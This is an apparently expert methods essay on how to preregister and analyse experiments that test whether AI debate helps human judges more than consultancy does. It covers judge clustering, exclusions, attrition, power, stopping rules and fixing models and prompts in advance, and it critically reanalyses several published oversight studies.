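| GPT-4 | 78% of 87 | 80% of 76 |

With human debaters, a proportion test, which compares two percentages, gave p = 0.04. The percentages correspond to 130 correct judgments in debate and 71 in consultancy. If one more debate judgment had been wrong, accuracy in debate would still have rounded to 84%, but p would have been about 0.06.

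With GPT-4 there was no significant difference. This doesn't establish that debate works with skilled people and fails with a weaker AI system, although Michael and colleagues see a trend in this direction. A significant gap in only one of the two rows doesn't show that the gaps differ. That requires testing the difference between them, which is 12 points. Even if every judgment were independent, the test would give a p-value of about 0.15.

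Michael and colleagues acknowledge that the judgments were not fully independent, because some shared a story or a question and the mix of participants differed between conditions. The judges also differed in skill, and the best two judged a combined 36 human debates without a mistake.

### Ten judgments by one judge

Because some people judge better than others, ten judgments from one person reveal less about a protocol than single judgments from ten people. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how alike one judge's results are. It is 0 if judges don't differ and 1 if each judge is either always right or always wrong. When every judge makes *m* judgments, the variance of a condition's accuracy is larger than it would be with independent judgments by a factor of

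1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ

Suppose the Petersen team assigns 15 judges to debate and another 15 to consultancy, with ten sessions per judge. Judges are right in 126 of 150 debates (84%) and 111 of 150 consultancies (74%). If the judgments were independent, the standard error of the gap would be 4.7 points, which gives z = 2.13 and p = 0.03.

If ρ is 0.05, a modest amount of variation, the standard deviation of the judges' underlying accuracy is about nine points. The variance grows by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.05 = 1.45, so the standard error rises to 5.7 points, z falls to 1.77 and p becomes 0.08. The 150 judgments in each condition give about as much information as 103 independent ones. A team that ran the ordinary test anyway would have a false positive rate of about 10% instead of 5%, or about 24% if ρ were 0.2.

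One remedy is to calculate each judge's share of correct answers and run a t-test on those 30 numbers. This is hard to get wrong, and in this example p would be about 0.09. But it doesn't measure differences between questions, and it needs adjusting if some judges complete many more sessions than others.

Researchers can also estimate the variation between judges with a mixed model. For judge *j* in condition *s*, Michael and colleagues fitted

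logit P(correct) = β₀ + β*ₛ* + *uⱼ* + *uₛⱼ*

The logit is the logarithm of the odds, β₀ is the starting level, and β*ₛ* is the effect of the condition. The random effects are *uⱼ*, how good the judge is in general, and *uₛⱼ*, how much better or worse the judge is in that condition. In this model, human consultancy roughly halved the odds of a correct judgment compared with human debate (p = 0.0487). The fitted variation corresponds, by a rough conversion, to a ρ of about 0.02 in human debate and 0.09 in human consultancy, so the 0.05 in the invented example is realistic.

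The result barely holds, and the model has no term for questions or stories. Michael and colleagues defend this omission by showing that results on the same question varied about as much as results overall, but with around 1.5 sessions per question, they had little data for that comparison.

### The same judges in both formats

The calculation changes if 15 judges each take part in ten debates and ten consultancies. A good judge now raises accuracy in both formats, so their skill partly cancels out of the gap. If ρ′ is the correlation between a judge's results in one format and their results in the other, the factor becomes

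1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ − *m* × ρ′

If skill carries over completely, ρ′ is also 0.05 and the factor is 0.95. The ten-point gap then gives p = 0.03, slightly better than with independent judgments and with half as many people. If skill at judging debates is unrelated to skill at judging consultancies, ρ′ is 0 and p goes back to 0.08. The team can't know in advance which case is closer to the truth, so it should register an analysis that estimates both correlations or uses each judge's difference in accuracy between the formats.

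Using the same judges for both formats makes order matter, because people improve with practice. The team can deal with this by mixing the two formats at random. Michael and colleagues could not do so because they developed consultancy months after the debates began. When they started regular feedback sessions, their participants were already experienced with human debates but still learning to handle consultants. Some of the 10-point gap may therefore be due to experience, and a random effect for each judge does not correct for this.

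Answers to the same question can be correlated, just as answers from the same judge can, and often more strongly. In Recchia and colleagues' second experiment, where everyone answered the same 48 questions, the standard deviation between questions was about three times that between people (0.85 against 0.29 on the logit scale). Most of the difference in difficulty cancels out if both formats use the same questions. With different questions, one format may get the easier set, and recruiting more judges won't correct that. Suppose all 15 judges in each condition of the original example answer the same ten questions, but debate and consultancy have different sets. With a correlation of 0.1 between answers to the same question, the factor grows from 1.45 to 2.85 and p rises to about 0.21.

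### When people take part more than once

Repeated participation matters in several ways in Jain and colleagues' recent fact-checking experiments. In the first round, 475 people without AI help rated 1,918 sentences and were right 75.1% of the time. The AI fact-checker was right on 87.7%. Jain and colleagues then combined the two, using the fact-checker's verdict when its confidence was above 62% and the human raters' majority verdict for the other 280 sentences. The combined method was right on 89.3%, significantly more than the fact-checker alone (p = 0.012).

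That gain amounts to about 30 sentences. Jain and colleagues chose the 62% threshold because it was among those that worked best on these same sentences, and they acknowledge that they had no separate data for setting it, so the 89.3% is probably somewhat too high. They could have avoided the problem by fixing the threshold on one set of sentences and registering it before testing it on another.

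In the second round, ten separate groups of raters worked with different kinds of help or none. Only the group that saw search results and quoted evidence was significantly more accurate than unaided raters (73.3% against 67.3%, p = 0.023). The analysis had a random effect for each participant but none for sentences, which is a minor concern because all the groups drew on the same sentences. A more serious concern is that this was the only significant improvement in nine comparisons with unaided raters, and one p-value of 0.023 among nine is not remarkable.

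Jain and colleagues then collected more ratings with the evidence display and let people from all the earlier experiments take part again. Combining these ratings with the fact-checker's verdicts gave 91.3% accuracy, against 89.3% with the unaided ratings from the first round (p = 0.001). But the later raters may also have had more practice, which Jain and colleagues acknowledge could have contributed to the gain. Correcting for clustering cannot separate the effect of practice from that of the evidence, because clustering affects the uncertainty of an estimate, whereas a difference in experience shifts the estimate itself.

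By the third round, unaided raters had improved from 75.1% to 82.7%. The evidence display no longer improved accuracy significantly, and showing raters everything, including the fact-checker's confidence, reduced accuracy on the 280 difficult sentences from 74.1% to 70.0% (p = 0.004). People could join several of the four experiments in this round, but the analysis included a random effect only for conversation, not for person. This omission probably had little effect on this result, because each person would have rated only about four of the difficult sentences in an experiment. A ρ of 0.05 would raise p to roughly 0.007.

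It is less clear why the evidence display stopped helping. Jain and colleagues conclude that raters had become too skilled to need it. The other possibility is that it never helped much and the gain in the second round was mostly chance. To find out, a team could recruit new and experienced raters, randomly assign raters in each group to work with or without the display, and preregister a comparison of how much it helps each group.

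### A sample clause

Registering a mixed model is no guarantee that it will run. Recchia and colleagues' planned models for their first experiment sometimes failed to converge or produced singular fits, which usually means that the data could not support all the random effects. They reported simpler models alongside. For their second experiment they registered a t-test as the primary analysis and said in advance when they would fall back on simpler versions of the mixed model. A clause for the Petersen study could do the same:

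> Thirty judges will each judge ten debates and ten assigned consultancies, in random order, with one question per story. Each question will appear equally often in both formats. A judgment is correct if the judge's final probability for the answer in the key is above 50%, half correct if it is exactly 50%, and wrong if it is lower. The judge is the unit of analysis. For each judge, we will subtract accuracy in consultancy from accuracy in debate, then test whether the mean of the 30 differences differs from zero (two-sided t-test, 5% threshold). Only a significant difference in favour of debate will count as support for our hypothesis. We will also fit a logistic mixed model to the 600 judgments, leaving out those at exactly 50%, with a fixed effect of format, random intercepts for judge and question, and a random effect of format for each judge. If the model does not converge or the fit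 is singular, we will drop the random effect of format. If the problem remains, we will report that the model failed. We will claim that the result extends to other questions of this kind only if the mixed model also shows a significant advantage for debate. As secondary outcomes, which we will not use to judge the hypothesis, we will report accuracy in consultancies where the consultant defended the wrong answer, and the AI model's accuracy when we give it the full story and ask each question once.

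## Excluding judges, losing judges and deciding when to stop

After fixing the accuracy measure and the test in their plan, researchers still have to decide whose judgments to count. Some judges click through a session without reading it, some leave halfway, and some may ask a chatbot for the answer. Certain ways of excluding these judges can make one protocol seem better than another when the two work equally well, and so can recruiting judges until the researchers see the result they hoped for.

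### Before or after the judge meets the protocol

Random assignment makes the judges in debate and consultancy alike on average, even in ways nobody has measured. If the team excludes judges because of something it recorded before they saw any arguments, the remaining judges are still randomly split between the two protocols. If it excludes them because of something they did during the session, the protocol may have influenced who stays, and the two groups may no longer be alike. Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018) warn in *How Conditioning on Posttreatment Variables Can Ruin Your Experiment* that researchers often distort their results this way without noticing.

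Most of the usual reasons for removing a judge come in a safe and an unsafe version:

| Reason | Evidence from before the session | Evidence from during or after it |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Time spent on the instructions | Time spent on the debate or consultancy |
| Failed comprehension check | Questions about the rules | Questions about the arguments |
| Suspected chatbot use | A typed answer to a practice question | Pasted text in the judge's questions to the debaters |
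| Prior knowledge of the answer | Whether the judge has read the story | The judge's claim afterwards to have known the answer |
| Unfinished session | Leaving before the team assigns a format | Leaving after that |

Excluding a judge is safe if the protocol could not have affected the evidence for doing so, even if the team finds that evidence after the session. For example, the team can remove a judge if an old participant list shows that they worked on the same story two years ago. Asking judges afterwards whether they already knew the answer is riskier, because a convincing debate may leave people feeling that they knew it all along. Chatbot use is also hard to handle by exclusion, because a longer transcript gives judges more reason to paste it into a chatbot. It is better to block copying than to try to identify chatbot users later.

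### A time limit that creates a gap

Suppose the Petersen team randomly assigns 100 judges to debate and 100 to consultancy, for one session each. In both groups, 80 judges are careful and are right 80% of the time, while 20 click through without reading and are right 50% of the time. Accuracy is therefore 74% in both formats. The team then drops everyone who finished in under three minutes. This removes all 20 careless judges from consultancy but only five from debate, because debate transcripts take longer to page through.

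| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with everyone included | 74% | 74% |
| Careful judges left after the rule | 80 | 80 |
| Careless judges left after the rule | 15 | 0 |
| Accuracy after the rule | 75% | 80% |

Consultancy now leads by five points solely because of the rule. A larger study would not correct this. A five-point gap would usually not be significant with 100 judges per format, but with 1,000 per format and the same proportions, the p-value would be about 0.02.

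The team could instead drop the fastest 20% of judges in each format, which in this example would remove exactly the careless ones. This works only because both formats have the same share of careless judges and those judges are always the fastest. If debates were so tedious that careful judges also clicked through them, their carelessness would reflect a real defect of debate, and removing those judges would hide it.

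The safest primary analysis is an intention-to-treat analysis, which includes everyone the team randomised, in their assigned format, whether or not they paid attention. In the example, it correctly finds no difference. Its disadvantage, usually an acceptable one, is that careless judges dilute real effects. If debate raised careful judges from 80% to 90% and did nothing for careless ones, the gap would be eight points instead of ten, and the team would have to recruit about 70% more judges to detect it than if it could remove exactly the careless ones.

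Attention checks have the same problem as time limits if they come too late. *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023) reports an experiment in which participants rated 40 headlines, some of them with fact-checks from a language model or from people. The researchers told participants beforehand to answer "Yes" to a headline claiming that the sky is yellow, and excluded everyone who got this wrong. The check was a realistic test of attention because it looked like the rest of the task, but it came up while participants were receiving different kinds of help. Among participants asked which headlines they would share, attrition differed significantly between those who saw human fact-checks and those who saw none (p < 0.001 after correction for several comparisons).

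Attention checks are also less accurate than they look. *A General Statistical Framework for Attention and Manipulation Checks* (Nakamura and Imai, 2026) reanalyses a survey experiment by Adam Berinsky and colleagues that included four attention checks. Pass rates ranged from 69% to 81%, and the correlations between checks were only 0.41 to 0.47. A team that picks one of four such checks after seeing the data is effectively choosing among four different samples.

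Nakamura and Imai propose a way to estimate the effect on attentive people without relying on any single check. It requires at least three checks whose errors are unrelated among attentive people and among inattentive people, plus some further assumptions. In the Berinsky experiment, its estimate was larger than the estimate from either the full sample or the people who passed the checks. An oversight team could use the method as a secondary analysis, but three questions about the same quotation could not serve as the three checks, because a judge who misread the quotation would probably get all three wrong.

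Checking attention before assigning a format is simpler. The analysis plan in *Foreign influencer operations* (2026), a study of how TikTok shapes American views of China, does this with a question about film tastes that tells respondents to tick "Romance" and "Science Fiction" whatever they like to watch. Such a check will not catch people who lose interest later, but the format can't affect who fails it.

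### Judges who leave

Attrition, the loss of participants after assignment, does the same damage as exclusion, except that judges remove themselves. Suppose 100 judges start a debate and 100 start a consultancy. Ten abandon the debate, perhaps because it is longer, and four abandon the consultancy. Of those who finish, 76 of 90 are right in debate and 72 of 96 in consultancy. The result depends on what the team assumes about the others:

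| Treatment of unfinished sessions | Debate | Consultancy | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 84% | 75% | 9 |
| Count them as half right | 81% | 74% | 7 |
| Count them as wrong | 76% | 72% | 4 |
| Count them as wrong in debate and right in consultancy | 76% | 76% | 0 |

The last row is the worst case for debate and is probably too pessimistic. Trimming bounds give a narrower range if the team can assume that anyone who would finish a debate would also finish a consultancy. Consultancy then has six extra finishers who would have given up on a debate. The team can't tell which six they are, so it removes six correct consultancy judgments to get one limit and six wrong ones to get the other. This puts debate's lead between 4 and 11 points.

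The plan in *Foreign influencer operations* calls for trimming bounds or reweighted results, as appropriate, if attrition differs between groups at the 5% threshold. With ten unfinished sessions in one group and four in the other, the p-value is about 0.10, so an oversight team using that condition would not report the bounds, even though the lower bound is less than half the estimated lead. With samples this small, it is better to report the bounds whatever the test result.

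If judges in an oversight study state a probability after every round, as they did in Michael and colleagues' experiment, researchers still have a usable answer from anyone who leaves early. They can preregister that a judge's last stated probability counts as final.

### 448 debates and 448 consultancies

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested whether debate helps people judge claims on which they already hold strong beliefs. It had more than twice as many sessions as Michael and colleagues' study, but exclusion and recruitment both raise questions about it. It used 121 claims about COVID-19, such as that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones. GPT-4o argued both sides in debate and a randomly chosen side in consultancy, and could cite reliable and unreliable sources. Judges could question it over three rounds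 but could not look at the sources. They gave a verdict and a confidence rating before and after each session.

The team surveyed 650 people on the recruitment platform Prolific and shortlisted 158 for clear and consistent answers and demographic balance. It then filtered them for completion time and thoroughness, which left 68 judges, 34 with mainstream views and 34 sceptics. Sceptics were defined as people who thought that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks were ineffective. All 68 judges did the consultancies. The team then chose 51 of them for the debates, favouring "thoughtful engagement and well-articulated reasoning". After quality filtering, which in consultancy meant removing incomplete and abnormally short sessions, 448 sessions remained in each protocol.

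| Judges | Debate, first to final accuracy | Consultancy, first to final accuracy | Final gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% to 70.1% | 61.4% to 60.0% | 10.1 (p < 0.01) |
| Mainstream | 64.2% to 71.1% | 63.4% to 55.9% | 15.2 (p < 0.01) |
| Sceptical | 62.0% to 69.0% | 59.3% to 64.3% | 4.7 (p = 0.2) |

Confidence was also more accurate after debate, with a Brier score (the average squared gap between stated probability and truth) of 0.231 against 0.335.

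These are large differences, but the judges were not randomly assigned to protocols. Everyone who judged debates had already practised on consultancies, and the team had picked them for the quality of their work. Suppose the 17 judges who did not go on to debate had done an average number of consultancies and been right half the time. The other 51 would then have been right in about 63% of theirs, and debate's lead would shrink from ten points to just under seven, with a p-value of about 0.05 even before allowing for repeated judgments. First answers were almost as accurate in consultancy as in debate, so the chosen judges do not seem to have known much more about COVID-19, but they may have been better at using the arguments. The data are public, so anyone could compare the 51 judges' accuracy in debates with their accuracy in consultancies, which would control for selection but not for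 practice.

The filters are less worrying than the time limit in the invented example, because sessions averaged about 11 minutes in both protocols. But Rahman and colleagues do not say how short "abnormally short" was, how many sessions they removed from each protocol, or whether they set the rule in advance. They mention no preregistration, power calculation or stopping rule. They also do not explain why both protocols had exactly 448 sessions, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. They may have collected debates until the numbers matched, which would be harmless if they had planned it beforehand and had not looked at the results while collecting them.

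The team must have planned the split by belief to some extent, since it recruited equal numbers of each group. It also measured beliefs before the sessions, so the protocol could not affect who counted as a sceptic. However, Matthew Blackwell and colleagues point out that questions asked before an experiment can prime people to see it in a more political light, and that some studies have found priming effects that last for weeks.

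The paper reports p = 0.2 for the sceptics' 4.7-point gap in the text, but p < 0.01 in a figure caption. An ordinary comparison of the two percentages gives about 0.3, so the caption is almost certainly wrong. The sceptics' accuracy rose from first to final by 7.0 points in debate and 5.0 in consultancy, a difference of only two points.

Rahman and colleagues stress that debate helped mainstream judges more than sceptics, but their own test of that difference gave p = 0.13. Sceptics and mainstream judges did about equally well in debate, and the contrast comes mainly from consultancy, where mainstream judges got worse. The team also ran a separate model for each protocol, adjusting for political stance in consultancy and for type of residence in debate. These two models are exploratory because the team chose the control variables partly by stepwise selection, which keeps or drops variables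 according to how well they fit the data.

Rahman and colleagues also divided sessions by the judge's initial confidence, into bands of 0–40%, 40–70% and 70–100%, without saying when they chose the limits. In all three bands, judges who started with the right answer abandoned it significantly less often in debate than in consultancy (12% against 41% in the lowest band, 13% against 27% in the highest). Moving the limits a little would probably not change this finding. Judges who started with the wrong answer corrected it about equally often in both protocols.

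In a registration, the team can limit subgroup analyses to one or two, define the groups by something recorded before assignment, and state that it will test the difference between the subgroups' gaps. With two equally large subgroups, that difference has twice the standard error of the overall gap, so the team would need about four times as many judges as in the main comparison to detect a difference of the same size.

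### How many judges, and when to stop

Power is the probability that a study will find a significant difference if a difference of a given size exists. For 80% power at the 5% threshold, with independent judgments and true accuracies *p*₁ and *p*₂, each format needs roughly

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

judgments. To tell 84% from 74%, that makes 257 per format. Telling 79% from 74% takes about 1,125. The team should enter the smallest gap that would matter to someone choosing between the formats. The gap from an earlier small study is a poor guide because it is often exaggerated. With 154 debates and 96 consultancies, Michael and colleagues would have found a true ten-point gap significant only about half the time, and a gap much below ten points could not have reached significance at all. If the true gap were five points, any significant result in favour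 of debate would have had to overstate it about twofold.

The power calculation changes when each judge makes several judgments. The Petersen team's draft registration has 30 judges who each complete ten debates and ten consultancies. Assuming a correlation of 0.05 between one judge's results, power to detect a ten-point gap is about 86% if skill carries over fully between formats and 68% if it doesn't carry over at all. Forty judges would give about 80% power even in the worse case, so the team should recruit more judges.

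Power calculations assume that the team tests its hypothesis once. If it tests after every few judges and stops as soon as p falls below 5%, each look gives chance another opportunity. The false positive rate then grows as follows, assuming equally spaced looks and no real difference:

| Number of looks | False positives when stopping at p < 5% | Threshold at every look that keeps the total at 5% |
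|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 8.3% | 2.9% |
| 3 | 10.7% | 2.2% |
| 5 | 14.2% | 1.6% |
| 10 | 19.3% | 1.1% |

A team with unlimited patience would eventually reach significance every time.

Sequential designs make early looks at the data legitimate by fixing their number and a stricter threshold in advance. The right-hand column follows a method by the statistician Stuart Pocock. Another method, by Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming, uses a very strict threshold early on and an almost normal one at the end. With two looks, the team stops halfway only if p is below about 0.5%, and otherwise tests at 4.8% when all the data are in. This barely reduces power. But with 40 judges and a true ten-point gap, the study would stop halfway at most about one time in four, so a small study saves little data collection. A study that stops early also tends to overestimate the effect, because it stops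 when the gap happens to look large.

Even without a sequential design, the team can monitor its study as long as it doesn't compare the formats. Counting completed sessions or looking for software faults does not affect the false positive rate. Stopping on a fixed date is also fine, because the date does not depend on the results.

The team should also preregister a rule for replacing judges. If someone fails a check before assignment, the team can recruit another person. Replacing judges excluded after assignment restores the sample size but doesn't restore the balance between the groups. In the time-limit example, the team could recruit until 100 judges in each format had passed, and consultancy would still lead by five points. It is better to expect some losses and randomise more judges from the start. If about one in ten will leave, starting with 45 judges is enough to end up with 40.

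### A sample clause

The Petersen team could add the following to its registration, replacing the earlier figure of 30 judges:

> We will randomise 45 judges, each to their own random order of ten debates and ten assigned consultancies. We expect about 40 to finish, which gives roughly 80% power to detect a ten-point gap even if skill does not carry over between formats. Before randomisation, candidates will answer four questions about the rules and one attention question, and tell us whether they have read any of the stories. We will turn away and replace anyone who gets more than one question wrong or has read a story. We will not exclude or replace anyone after randomisation. If a judge abandons a session, their last stated probability counts as final, or 50% if they stated none. Sessions never started count as missing. If a judge started no session in one of the formats, we will set their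 difference in accuracy to zero. We will report unfinished and missing sessions for each format, with trimming bounds, whether or not the numbers differ significantly. As a secondary analysis, we will repeat the primary test without sessions shorter than three minutes and without sessions in which the judge pasted text, and report how many we removed from each format. Our only subgroup analysis will compare judges with and without debating experience, which we will record before randomisation. We will test whether debate's advantage differs between the two groups and will not interpret a significant result in only one of them as a difference. We will stop collecting data when every judge has finished or left, or on 30 June, whichever comes first, and will not compare the formats before then.

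## Fixing the models, prompts and questions in advance

The Petersen team's registration now covers the judges and the statistics, but it does not specify the AI model, its instructions or the stories it will argue about. The team can change any of these in an afternoon, before paying any judges, and a change can affect debate and consultancy differently.

### How the AI side can tilt the comparison

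| Choice | Could favour debate | Could favour consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Model | One that lies well, since nobody contradicts a consultant | One that lies badly, since judges see through it |
| Prompts | More rounds of polishing for the debate prompts | More rounds of polishing for the consultancy prompts |
| Number of rounds | Enough rounds for the honest debater to rebut | One round of debate against several rounds of questions to a consultant |
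| Selection among sampled arguments | Picking the consultant's most persuasive argument | Picking only the dishonest debater's most persuasive argument |
| Questions | Ones that a single quotation settles | Ambiguous ones, where a false answer is easy to defend against an opponent |
| Transcripts | Debates written beforehand, with the poor ones removed | Live questions to the consultant but none to the debaters |

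Model choice matters partly because developers train most models to be honest. Kenton and colleagues suspect that this training made their models worse at defending wrong answers. A model without this training would probably mislead judges more often in consultancy, which would make debate look better by comparison.

Prompts can work against the same training. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 argue about little-known scientific and technological developments. They instructed each debater to stay consistent with a broader view of the topic, either true or false, because two truthful models might otherwise end up arguing for the same position in different words.

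Some models will refuse to argue for a wrong answer, and the team needs a rule for handling refusals. Suppose a team plans 100 consultancy sessions, half with an honest consultant and half with a dishonest one. Judges are right in 88% of sessions when the consultant is honest and 60% when it lies, but the model refuses to lie in 10 of the 50 sessions where it should. If the team asks again until the model complies, accuracy is 74%. If it drops the refusals, accuracy is 76%. If it shows them to the judges, who then guess the right answer, accuracy is 78%.

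Other choices have made little difference when language models were the judges. For their main debates, Kenton and colleagues sampled four versions of each argument and had the debater model pick the most persuasive. Using a single sample instead did not substantially change judges' accuracy, and neither did cutting debates and consultancies from three rounds to one. But human judges may tire of long transcripts or learn more from a rebuttal, so an oversight team should still fix these settings in advance.

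The same study sampled 128 questions from each of nine question sets, and its results clearly depended on the choice of questions. Where the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see, every judge model except the weakest did better with debate than alone. Where everyone had the same information and the questions contained no images, one of four judge models gained significantly from debate (p = 0.037), another did not (p = 0.1), and the weakest and the strongest did better alone. Debate beat assigned consultancy on both kinds of question, so the question set mattered mostly for the comparison with unaided judges.

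Removing questions late can also bias the result. Kenton and colleagues examined 12 debates in which their strongest judge model wrongly answered a question from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. In six of them, the dishonest debater had exploited an ambiguity in the question. Removing such questions may be sensible, but a team that does so after reading the debates removes debate's failures and keeps consultancy's.

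The team has to choose between live sessions and transcripts generated beforehand. Carro and colleagues produced 200 debates in advance, two for each of 100 pairs of claims, with the order of the arguments swapped. Generating the debates in advance ensures that the model can't change partway through the experiment, and the team can register the transcripts themselves. But several judges may then read the same transcript, so their answers are no longer independent. Consultancy is harder to prepare in advance because judges normally question the consultant. If debates are fixed texts and consultancies are live conversations, any difference in results could come from having an opponent or from the chance to ask questions.

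### From strong anchoring to none

*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) lists about thirty choices of this kind. The paper, published at the International Conference on Machine Learning, covers experiments in which AI models are the participants, such as economic games or tests of cognitive bias. The choices include the model's family, version and sampling settings; the wording and order of the prompt; the tools and memory available to the model; how to handle refusals and malformed answers; and which pilot studies to report. Many of them have no natural default, and a published paper usually shows only the combination its authors chose.

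To show how much such choices matter, Vaccaro tested language models for anchoring, the tendency of an initial number to pull later estimates towards it. She combined nine models from three families, three system prompts, three distances between the anchor and a plausible answer, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers. That makes

9 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 5 × 2 = 2,430

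specifications. For each she calculated an index that is zero if the anchor has no effect and positive if it attracts the estimates. People typically score between 0.3 and 0.6. The models' results ran from clearly negative, meaning that the anchor repelled the estimates, to above 1. A researcher could therefore have reported human-like anchoring, no anchoring or the reverse, and could even have found three models from different families that appeared to confirm any of these.

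The range somewhat exaggerates a typical researcher's freedom because each specification uses only one question. Most studies would average over several, which would bring the results closer together. Some of the variation may also be real, since a distant anchor could well work differently from a near one. Vaccaro presents the exercise as an illustration and draws no conclusion about whether models anchor.

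She also proposes a template for registering such experiments. It asks for:

- the exact model version ("gpt-4-0125-preview", not "GPT-4"), the date of access, the sampling settings, and the limits on length and retries
- every prompt word for word, including system messages and examples
- the pilot history, meaning how many prompts and which models the researchers tried, and whether early results shaped the hypotheses
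- the rules for refused or malformed responses
- all the models and prompts in any robustness check, with a promise to report every result
- decision rules for studies that proceed in stages, such as switching to harder questions if pilot accuracy exceeds 90%
- a statement that data collection has not begun, and plans for sharing the outputs and code.

Most of this carries over to studies with human judges. In those studies the model is part of what participants see rather than a participant itself, so changing its version or prompt changes the treatment. The parts about extracting answers from a model's text, or using a second model to score them, matter only for pilots, because people can enter a probability directly. An oversight team should also report its pilot history separately for each format, so that readers can tell if it wrote fifteen versions of the debate prompts and only one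 of the consultancy prompt.

### Is it worth registering a one-dollar experiment?

The economist John Horton argued in an early draft of *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023) that preregistration is unlikely to work for experiments on AI models. In his view, a registry works because each experiment has a fixed cost. When an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, "it is hard to see what the benefit would be", because a researcher could run it a hundred times and then register the version that worked. Horton proposed making it easy for anyone to copy the code, insert their own access key and rerun the experiment, so that others could check whether small changes in wording alter the result.

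Vaccaro draws the opposite conclusion from the same facts. She argues that researchers will make more attempts if each one takes almost no time or money, so they need a plan to restrain them. She notes that registration is now widely accepted for reviews of published studies, even though anyone can easily reanalyse those studies endlessly. She adds that public code makes the final version reproducible but doesn't reveal the versions that the researchers abandoned, and leaves reviewers, who have little time, to look for them.

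In February 2026, Horton, Filippas and Manning published a revised version of the paper whose conclusion no longer includes the one-dollar argument. They acknowledge that researchers can try prompt after prompt until they get the answer they want. To address this, they still recommend showing results under many variations of the prompt and publishing all code.

Neither proposal fully addresses secret searching. Vaccaro asks for the pilot history in her template, but she concedes that dishonest researchers can lie about it. The variations that Horton and colleagues propose are harder to fake if someone else chooses them, but researchers normally choose their own. Registering the variations in advance would combine the two proposals.

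Horton's argument mostly supports registering oversight experiments with people. He thinks a registry needs experiments to have a fixed cost, and these do because judges are expensive. Nor can a team easily rerun a study with 45 people. Everything the team does with models before recruiting the judges, however, is cheap.

### When a pilot picks the winner

Kenton and colleagues used language models as judges because they cost less than people and allowed faster iteration. Their study took about five million model calls, a scale no one could match with human judges, and they leave testing with human judges to future work. Another team might reasonably use such runs to prepare a study with people. Whether this is legitimate piloting depends on what the team looks at and what it later claims.

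Some uses of model judges are harmless. The team can use them to check whether debaters exceed the length limit, the quotation checker fails or a prompt produces refusals. They can also help set the difficulty of the questions, provided the team looks only at accuracy across both formats combined, so that it doesn't learn which format is ahead. For example, the team could adopt the rule, "If model judges are right in more than 95% of all sessions, we will use the reserve questions."

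Pilots can bias the registered experiment if the team compares debate with consultancy in each one and keeps the set-up with the largest gap. Suppose there are 20 reasonable combinations of model, prompt and question set. Debate has no advantage on average, but its lead varies between combinations with a standard deviation of five points. In the best of the 20, debate will lead by about nine points among model judges. If leads among model judges and human judges correlate at 0.5, debate will lead by nearly five points among human judges in that combination. The team can then register that combination, recruit new judges and follow the plan exactly.

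The significance test in the human study would still be valid, because the judges are new. If people did equally well in both formats in the chosen set-up, the test would find a difference only 5% of the time. But it would be wrong to conclude that debate beats consultancy in general, because debate has no advantage on average across the 20 set-ups, and the team picked the one in which it did best with model judges. Readers of the preregistration would not know this unless the plan included the pilots.

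A team that had seen Kenton and colleagues' results could register any of three comparisons and be fairly sure of the winner. With assigned sides, judges were more accurate in debate than in consultancy throughout. The other two comparisons are between open consultancy and open debate, in which one debater defends the answer the model prefers and the other must oppose it. On questions with a hidden text, where the model's preferred answer was right 88% of the time, judges were more accurate overall in open consultancy. But when the preferred answer was wrong, they were much more accurate in open debate. Kenton and colleagues report all three comparisons. A team that uses such results to design a human study should cite them and explain why its comparison matters for reasons other than the expected outcome.

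### Do model judges predict people?

A pilot with model judges is useful only if they behave somewhat like people, and the evidence that they do is weak. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028), while consultancy barely changed it (51.3% before, 48.8% after). Language models judging the same material gave conflicting results. When the models received no instruction about prior beliefs, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4% after debate (p = 0.044), while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9% (p = 0.068). A team's prediction about whether debate would help or hurt would therefore have depended on which of these models it used in the pilot.

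One likely reason is that these models could already answer most of the questions correctly, while the people could not. A model that is right 85% of the time at the start can't substitute for someone who is guessing. In addition, Kenton and colleagues found that model judges often favoured an answer because of its position, more so in debate than in other formats.

The result for human judges is less certain than it looks, however. The reported percentages are consistent with 92 judgments in debate and 80 in consultancy. With those counts, the nine-point gap in final accuracy has a p-value of about 0.24, and an accuracy of 57.6% is not significantly better than guessing. Judges in debate also started ten points lower, so they had more room to improve. Comparing the improvement in the two formats directly would be fairer, and the public data make this possible.

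In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal had a stronger model solve programming or logic puzzles and a weaker one judge whether each solution was correct. In consultancy, the stronger model defended its own solution, while in debate a second copy of it acted as critic and was free to agree or disagree. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) argues for this kind of comparison because it does not weaken consultancy by forcing the consultant to defend something false.

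| Stronger model / judge | Task | Debate's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 |

The leads are in macro-F1, a score that gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions. The first three are significant. Debate helped where the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones and the judge checked the critic's objections. Further rounds added little in those pairings, since judges who saw only the critic's first message reached the same verdict in 94–99% of cases.

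Debate can beat open consultancy by a wide margin, at least with model judges, but a team that tried only one pairing could have reported either a large effect or none. In a summary added after feedback, Elasky and colleagues say that debate helps once the judge exceeds a certain level of ability. They formed this explanation after seeing the results for five pairings, and they warn against treating their related finding about critics and judges as a law. Testing the explanation would require predicting the results for new pairings in advance.

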